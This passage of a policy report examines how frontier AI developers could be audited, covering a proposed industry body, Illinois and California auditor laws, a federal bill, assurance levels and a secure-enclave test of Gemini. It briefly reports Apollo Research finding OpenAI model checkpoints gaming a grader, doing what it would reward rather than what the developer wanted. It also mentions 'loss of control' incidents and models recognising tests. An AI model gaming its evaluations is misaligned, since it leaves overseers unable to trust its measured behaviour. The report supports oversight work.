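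Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that seems better suited to the problem. It would let developers share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Their proposal reportedly became part of the annual defence bill, which had not become law by early December. The exemption would make the Forum's exchanges safer but would not cover an agreement on release dates.

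### The case for SAFA and the case against

The best argument for SAFA is that developers could start it soon. The Trump administration does not want to license AI models, and Congress is divided. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing available under this administration. Developers can also pay for experts and computing power that CAISI cannot afford. Even modest rules on access and incident reports would improve on today's separate agreements, and a later law could make those rules compulsory.

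Critics reply that the companies would be paying for their own supervision. Kahn lists several complaints about FINRA, which at least has the SEC overseeing it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting found that it had not done so once in the first year. SLCG, which advises law firms in investment disputes and so may be inclined to see too little enforcement, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

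Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding with banks paying the agencies that rated their bonds, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that money from outside the industry pay for the standards, developers pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations. Developers would also commit to several years of funding and access together, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad report. This would remove much of the pressure on evaluators, but governments and foundations have not yet offered the outside money.

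They also want SAFA to certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. But Responsible Care's certificates for management systems had no measurable effect, so SAFA would also need to measure what the models do.

Smaller developers have a different worry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who was writing them. Costs alone could favour SAFA's founders. If preparing a model for SAFA's tests cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20 percent.

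Open-model developers could face a bigger obstacle. If SAFA required every developer to be able to correct a dangerous fault after release, Google could change the model on its own servers, but a company that had let people download its model could not change their copies. The rule would have a real safety purpose, because nobody can recall an open model that turns out to help terrorists, but it would also remove some of the founders' cheapest competitors. Exempting open models would leave a large gap in the rules, so the fairest solution is to give their developers a vote on the standards and a chance to appeal. Hassabis offered them seats on the board in July, but it is unclear from later reports whether SAFA would keep that promise.

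The most serious objection is that a developer could ignore SAFA. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis's essay at least outlined such a roadmap, since models would eventually have to pass the tests, but the companies cannot make the tests compulsory without the government.

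Certifying auditors would be one of SAFA's more realistic powers. If the six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire only SAFA-certified auditors, an auditor that approved careless work could lose its certificate and much of its business. That would give auditors a reason to be strict even when the developer paid them. But if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled certification, an auditor could also lose its certificate for being too strict.

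## Laws that put public authority behind private AI auditors

Unlike SAFA's founders, a legislature can make other developers submit to a test. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on private AI auditors, and members of Congress proposed a federal one. Private organisations would still do the auditing, but the government would decide what they must check or who is fit to check it.

### Illinois: a compulsory yearly audit

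Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. California and New York also regulate the largest developers, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

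The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor needs experience working with experts on the safety of advanced models but does not need a licence. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read sensitive material on site and forbid it to take notes.

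The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must explain each kind of redaction. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may know no more than the public about what was removed.

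The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own plan, skips the audit or misleads the public, but a bad audit carries no penalty of its own. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. $1 million is 0.2 percent of the smallest covered company's annual revenue. Bad publicity would probably worry most developers more than the penalty.

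The bigger weakness is that the auditor checks a developer against a plan the developer wrote itself. The plan has to cover ten subjects, such as how the company judges whether a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a company could pass by following a weak plan. It could also release several models between audits. Before each release it must publish how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to involve any.

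Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Most of the 2026 break-ins during Irregular's tests probably would not have counted as critical incidents, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

The law protects safety staff who report dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company who have the power to act. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously and update them every month on what the company has done in response. The protection does not cover reports to outside auditors. After the dismissals at OpenAI, that omission could make employees reluctant to help an auditor find problems.

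Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the bill. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) objected in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the bill depends on a profession that does not exist yet, which developers and auditors have until 2028 to create.

### California: rules for auditors whom developers need not hire

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state will recognise as expert in judging AI risks. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove them, for instance over a conflict of interest. Companies do not have to use these auditors, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

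Developers have only a modest legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an early version of the bill, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The legislature dropped this presumption. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, sponsored the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

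The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the independence rules. An auditor may not review its own work, which might be a problem for a firm like Goodfire that helps a developer correct its models. People who worked on a system for its developer must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it, but the final version lets them accept one as soon as they finish the audit.

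Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and their own board investigates them.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The largest developers | Auditors that want state recognition | Auditors that check compliance with state law |
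| Who may audit | A competent outsider without financial ties | Auditors that the state designates | Auditors on the state register |
| Who pays | The developer | The assessed company may pay | The law allows reasonable fees |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The state's criteria, but not necessarily any audit results | The register, but not necessarily any audit results |
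| What follows a bad result | A possible fine if the developer broke its plan | Nothing automatic | The auditor recommends fixes |
| Legal protection for the developer | None | The audit can serve as evidence in court | None |

Illinois requires audits but does not vet the auditors. California will vet auditors, but hiring one is optional for developers. A developer could choose a California-approved verifier for its Illinois audit but is not required to.

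### The federal bill

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026, but it has not become law. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, it would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. The developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers.

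The bill grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains how that draft would have worked. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would license the verifiers, who would examine both the company's models and its paperwork. If a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the verifier would tell the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could then ask a court for penalties or an order to stop the developer. Because a private verifier would not block a release itself, the arrangement might avoid the constitutional problem FINRA faced in the Alpine case. Neither Fathom nor AI Frontiers mentions a public report or any legal protection for a developer that passes.

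Developers disagree about how much power the government should have. Anthropic wants it to be able to block or deter a model's release if outside assessors find the risk unacceptable. OpenAI would limit the government to giving advice and would let each developer hire its own auditor. Either plan would give CAISI important new work, and it would probably need a much bigger budget.

### What an audit would contain

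An Illinois auditor could satisfy the law with a careful document review or with months of work inside the company, and an outsider might not know how to compare the two audits. Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

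- At Level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly draws conclusions about a particular system. This matches the best outside assessments in early 2026, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- At Level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and examines risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
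- At Level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted and needs deeper access than developers can safely arrange today.
- At Level 4, the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. This is not yet possible either.

If a developer claims that it tests every model for hacking skills before its staff start using it, a Level 1 auditor might repeat the tests on one model. A Level 2 auditor might also read the company's records and question the staff who ran the tests. A Level 4 auditor would have to be sure that the company had not hidden a model. Records of how the company divides its computing power could help, because they might reveal an undisclosed training run. METR's work at Anthropic had some features of Level 2, since METR compared what the company wrote privately with what it told the public.

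An audit at any level could cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, behaviour the developer did not intend, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check the developer's claims about each risk and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and best practice. They want auditors to review slow-changing things like management periodically, carry out extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically, whereas Illinois requires only a periodic review.

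An audit could also look at how a model developed during training. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* recounts how Apollo Research tested saved copies of an OpenAI model from one training run. In a scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier copy did what the grader would reward rather than what the developer wanted 40 percent of the time, and a late copy did so 87 percent of the time. An auditor with only the finished model could not have seen this change. Apollo thinks outsiders could examine training as it happens, which would avoid delaying the release.

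Evaluators have begun to set their own standards, such as AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The Forum cannot stop a developer from hiring an evaluator who ignores AEF-1, but state law might give the standard some force. Illinois auditors must follow generally accepted standards and best practices, and California's agency must consider existing standards, including those written by auditors. An official could then ask why an auditor had accepted far less time than AEF-1 recommends. But AEF-1 covers only the conditions for an evaluation, and auditors would need further standards for judging whether a company has kept its promises.

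### Testing Gemini with hidden questions

One obstacle to deeper access is that developers and evaluators both have secrets. An evaluator that tests a model over the developer's usual connection has to reveal its questions, and the developer could train later models on them. The evaluator could keep its questions secret if it had its own copy of the model, but developers almost never provide one.

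In the summer of 2026 AVERI and Google DeepMind tried a way around this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that had already been public for a year. They used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. AVERI's questions came from an unused reserve belonging to MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks. MINT Research describes the procedure, which in outline works like this:

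1. Google and the evaluator each submit the code they want to run. They can black out trade secrets, but software checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions and cannot send anything over a network.
2. Both sides approve the code and agree who will receive the results.
3. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed record of the code in the enclave, so that neither side can secretly replace it.
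4. Google sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave. Only the evaluator can decrypt the answers and grade them.
6. The evaluator gives Google a confidential report.

The pilot did not fully follow this design. Some of Google's code remained hidden and unchecked because rebuilding the model entirely from open-source components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, Google's services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to check it. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent.

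Hiding the test questions does not by itself show that the model in the enclave is the one customers use, and it cannot stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. AVERI and Google did not publish a safety score for Gemini, so the public learned only about the method.

The method should still be useful for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, where the questions themselves may be dangerous. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also used it with its own private questions about harmful content. The encryption probably slows the computer by less than 5 percent, and most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review. Testing the largest models this way is harder because they need many linked chips, while the model tested here fitted on one.

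### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Much of this legislation draws on Gillian Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets," in which the government would license private regulators and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a former White House official, proposed a version that he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom turned it into model legislation. Supporters think that private verifiers could keep up with the technology better than legislators can, and that competition would push verifiers to improve.

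Speakers at a February 2026 workshop said that evaluators typically try a handful of questions, but some failures appear only after hundreds of turns of conversation. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* argues that verifiers would compete to develop better tests. It also reports that companies' demand for verification services is still too low and that investors are hesitant.

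AI Frontiers objects that competition could make verifiers worse, because a developer that chooses and pays its verifier may prefer a lenient one. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a lenient verifier could lose its licence, but this deters leniency only if the government catches lenient verifiers often enough. If leniency earns a verifier an extra $10 million and losing its licence would cost it $40 million, the government has to catch more than one in four lenient verifiers to make leniency unprofitable. In Gujarat, false reports were common even though the regulator could revoke auditors' certificates. Fathom thinks participation should be compulsory where the risks are catastrophic and accepts that a competitive market fits voluntary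 verification better, so its position gives the market the smallest role where leniency would be most dangerous.

AI Frontiers would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay any resulting claims, so it would have a reason to inspect carefully and, like the nuclear plants' insurer, to charge safer companies less. But insurers set prices from past accidents, and there have been few in AI. The largest losses could also be more than an insurer can pay. If an insurer with $2 billion carelessly failed to prevent a $20 billion accident, it could lose at most $2 billion, and the developer or the victims would bear the other $18 billion.

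Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide whether to grant these requests. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance gives developers the right incentives only if liability law makes them responsible for the harm. The presumption in the early version of SB 813 would have weakened those incentives by making developers harder to sue. Compulsory insurance seems most promising for accidents that are expensive but not catastrophic, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems.

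Koivula and Tlaie propose that their common fund choose each company's assessor. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the largest companies, that would have been between $10 million and $50 million in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and replace each company's assessor after a set period. It would also give assessors a protected way to report interference.

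If the fund is voluntary, developers could cut their contributions after a harsh report. They might also get the nonprofit to choose agreeable assessors, especially since Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. A law could prevent such cuts by making contributions compulsory. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of what the state spends on administering its law, and it could fund audits the same way. Brundage has suggested a simpler rule, under which developers pay for an audit but cannot select the auditor. This would remove auditors' main reason to be lenient without creating a new fund, but someone independent would have to choose the auditor.

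### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments can also act after something goes wrong, even without a law on auditors. In September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. He blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

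A government investigator has powers that no embedded evaluator has. OpenAI chose METR and limited what it could ask, but OpenAI cannot choose California's attorney general, and a court can order the company to produce documents and witnesses. However, a lawsuit usually starts after the harm and can take years, and the company may have replaced the model several times by then.

The threat of a lawsuit could also affect what auditors write. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests, but a court could still order a developer to hand one over. A frank description of a flaw could become evidence that the developer knew about it, which gives the developer a reason to prefer an auditor that puts less in writing. California's rule, however, gives developers some reason to want a thorough audit, because one that found few problems would help them defend themselves.
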